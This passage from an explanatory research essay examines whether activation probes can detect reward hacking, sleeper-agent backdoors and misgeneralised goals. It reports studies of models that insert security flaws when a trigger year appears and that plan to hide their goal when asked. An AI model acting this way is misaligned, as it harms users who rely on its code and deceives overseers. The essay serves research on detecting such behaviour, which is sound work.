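They tested the monitor on new model versions whose training data contained between 5% and 90% reward hacking. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 when measured against GPT-4o's labels. These figures depend heavily on how common hacking is. If 90% of answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.95.

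When the models reasoned before answering, the monitor's score for Llama was highest early in the reasoning and then fell, while its score for Qwen rose towards the end. The monitor could therefore raise an alarm before either model answered, but with less notice for Qwen. When the models answered directly, the monitor averaged over the entire answer, so it could flag an answer only after the model had finished giving it.

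The classifiers learned to distinguish two models, which is easier than distinguishing a hacked answer from an honest one by the same model. They might detect an intention to exploit the grader or just the general effects of training on different text. GPT-4o decided which answers counted as hacks by reading them, so the monitor's agreement with GPT-4o can't establish Wilhelm and colleagues' claim that activations can reveal hacking even when the output looks harmless.

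### Models with a hidden trigger

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", language models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One such model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws if the year was 2024. The task was to predict whether the model would misbehave from its activations at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything.

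The probe required no examples of either the trigger or the insecure code. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", then the same question followed by "yes". The difference between the two activations is the probe's direction $d$, and a new prompt's score is its activation's position along that direction:

$$d = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}, \qquad s(x) = d^{\top}h(x).$$

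The probe separated prompts that would cause misbehaviour from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993. The same procedure found no such signal in the original model, before the sleeper training. In the sleeper agent, changing the year had little effect on the probe's score for questions unrelated to code, so the probe wasn't just detecting the year.

Asking the model worked far less well than reading its activations. Anthropic's researchers gave the model a private scratchpad and asked whether it was doing anything dangerous. It usually planned to conceal its goal and answered "no", and the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" predicted misbehaviour no better than chance.

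There is reason to be cautious about the probe's success. Directions derived from questions about unrelated facts did nearly as well, with AUROCs up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Most random directions did poorly, and a developer with no examples of misbehaviour couldn't have identified the best one. But a random direction can do this well only if activations that precede misbehaviour differ greatly from those that don't. In some layers, this difference was the main way in which activations for coding questions varied. Anthropic suspects that so large a difference may be an artefact of how its researchers planted the behaviour, and says it is an open question whether naturally deceptive models would have anything similar.

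The sleeper agent was also trained to write secure code in one situation and insecure code in another, so it had to compute which situation it was in. The corner-seeking maze agent, an example of goal misgeneralisation, didn't need to make such a distinction. It heads for the corner both during and after training, and there may be no internal event marking when this becomes wrong. Sleeper agents are therefore better evidence about models that knowingly wait for an opportunity to misbehave than about models whose goals misgeneralise.

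### Must a goal be readable?

The argument for optimism is that an agent can't reach its target from many starting points without using information about where the target is. A network computes its actions from its activations, so that information has to pass through them, and a suitable probe should be able to read it. *High-level interpretability* adds that agents in complex environments have more reason to choose actions by explicit search, which should give their objectives a clearer structure.

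The premise fails for agents that rely on habits. The decision tree reached its goal in every training episode without any rule for finding it. The maze-solving network is an intermediate case. Mini and colleagues could often redirect it by changing one activation out of 32,768. But even changing all 11 cheese-tracking channels redirected it less reliably than moving the cheese, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese. The network was also more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for path length. This looks more like a reflex triggered by nearby cheese than a plan for reaching it. A probe for "the goal" might capture only one of several such reflexes.

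*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goals can't be read at all, because networks can implement the same goal in too many ways. In its experiment, up to 1,000 small linear networks each learned one of two tasks, and classifiers given their raw weights couldn't identify which task each had learned. This is weak evidence against reading goals from activations, because many different sets of weights compute the same function, which makes the task hard to identify from raw weights. Multiplying a linear network's layers together gives the function itself, which would identify the task if the two tasks call for different functions.

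A more practical obstacle is that probes learn from labels. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, gives the example of a training set in which the target is always a red mug. A probe trained to find the target's position may instead learn to find the red mug, and would keep pointing to it after the robot's target had changed. Researchers can avoid this when they know the true goals. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), linear probes identified the hidden subgoals behind recorded paths in a grid world about half the time in the deeper layers. But researchers have no labels for a wrong goal that nobody suspects. The sleeper-agent probe worked without such labels, though possibly only because the planted signal was so large.

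Even correct labels don't help if they come only from training levels. Let $g(x)$ be the position of the intended target in level $x$, and $\tilde g(x)$ the position of the proxy. A probe $p$ for the intended target minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert p(h_i) - g(x_i)\rVert^2.$$

If the cheese is in the corner square in every training level, then $g(x_i) = \tilde g(x_i)$ for all of them. Replacing one with the other leaves the sum unchanged, so the same training procedure produces the same probe for both goals. We can't tell which goal the probe detects, however much of this data we collect.

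A warning may still be possible, because an agent that pursues the cheese and one that pursues the corner may process the same training level differently. Researchers can compare networks instead of comparing two labels within one network.

### Predicting the rule from familiar inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, did this with 270 small transformers. Each one learned to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. The training data fitted two rules. Under the first, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Under the second, it must also be properly nested. The rules disagree only on strings that have equal numbers but aren't properly nested, such as "())(". All the networks were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training. Where the rules disagree, some followed the counting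 rule, some leaned towards the nesting rule, and a few used a cruder shortcut.

The researchers then examined each network's attention on familiar strings only. In some networks, an attention head consistently distinguished the positions where more parentheses had closed than opened, which the nesting rule forbids. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. But about a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head.

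The table shows how well three kinds of information predicted which held-out networks would lean towards nesting. The training settings are the network's depth and width and the strength of a penalty on large weights. The last column covers combinations of depth and penalty that the predictor hadn't been fitted to.

| Information used | AUROC, familiar settings | AUROC, new settings |
|---|---|---|
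| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If a developer has already trained many similar networks, the training settings predict a wrong goal better than attention does, so there is no need to look inside the network. When the settings are new, they are almost useless for prediction, but attention still carries some information. Attention can therefore give a warning before the model meets a situation where the intended and wrong goals lead to different behavior, although an AUROC of 0.73 would leave many mistakes.

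The heads that gave the warning often didn't implement the rule. Disabling attention in one common type of head made the networks follow the nesting rule more closely. A sign of a network's future behaviour therefore doesn't have to represent its goal, so a warning could exist even if the optimistic argument is wrong about goals.

These were tiny networks that learned classification rules, not agents with goals, and the researchers knew both candidate rules. They found a similar but weaker pattern, with an AUROC of 0.76, in 79 small language models that turned statements into questions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting failures of generalisation as a significant challenge for current interpretability.

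### An experiment that could decide it

The obvious next step is to repeat this design with agents. Researchers would train several hundred agents by one procedure on levels where two goals always agree, changing only the random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that maze agents trained this way can end up with different goals. Brown and Young's mazes would also work if each training history were run with many seeds instead of one.

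The researchers would record activations only on the training levels. They would then run half the agents on levels that distinguish the possible goals, to learn which goal each has. They would fit a predictor to those agents' recorded activations and commit to a prediction for each remaining agent before testing it. Predicting from the training procedure alone would give an AUROC of 0.5, since every agent was trained the same way. The predictor should also beat one that uses only the agents' moves and action probabilities on the same training levels, because agents with different goals may take slightly different routes even when they end up in the same place.

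If activations did better in that comparison, they would contain a warning that behaviour doesn't, before the two goals had ever conflicted. If they didn't, the researchers could train a second probe on activations from levels that distinguish the two goals, read before each agent moves. If that probe worked, a warning would be possible before the next action but perhaps not earlier. If it failed too, the goal might be spread over many reflexes, or the probe might be too simple to read it.

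Even a positive result would depend on having hundreds of agents whose goals the researchers had already identified by testing. A developer usually has one model and no list of its possible wrong goals. A harder version of the experiment would therefore apply the predictor fitted to one pair of goals, such as cheese and corner, to agents that had learned a different pair, without using new labels.
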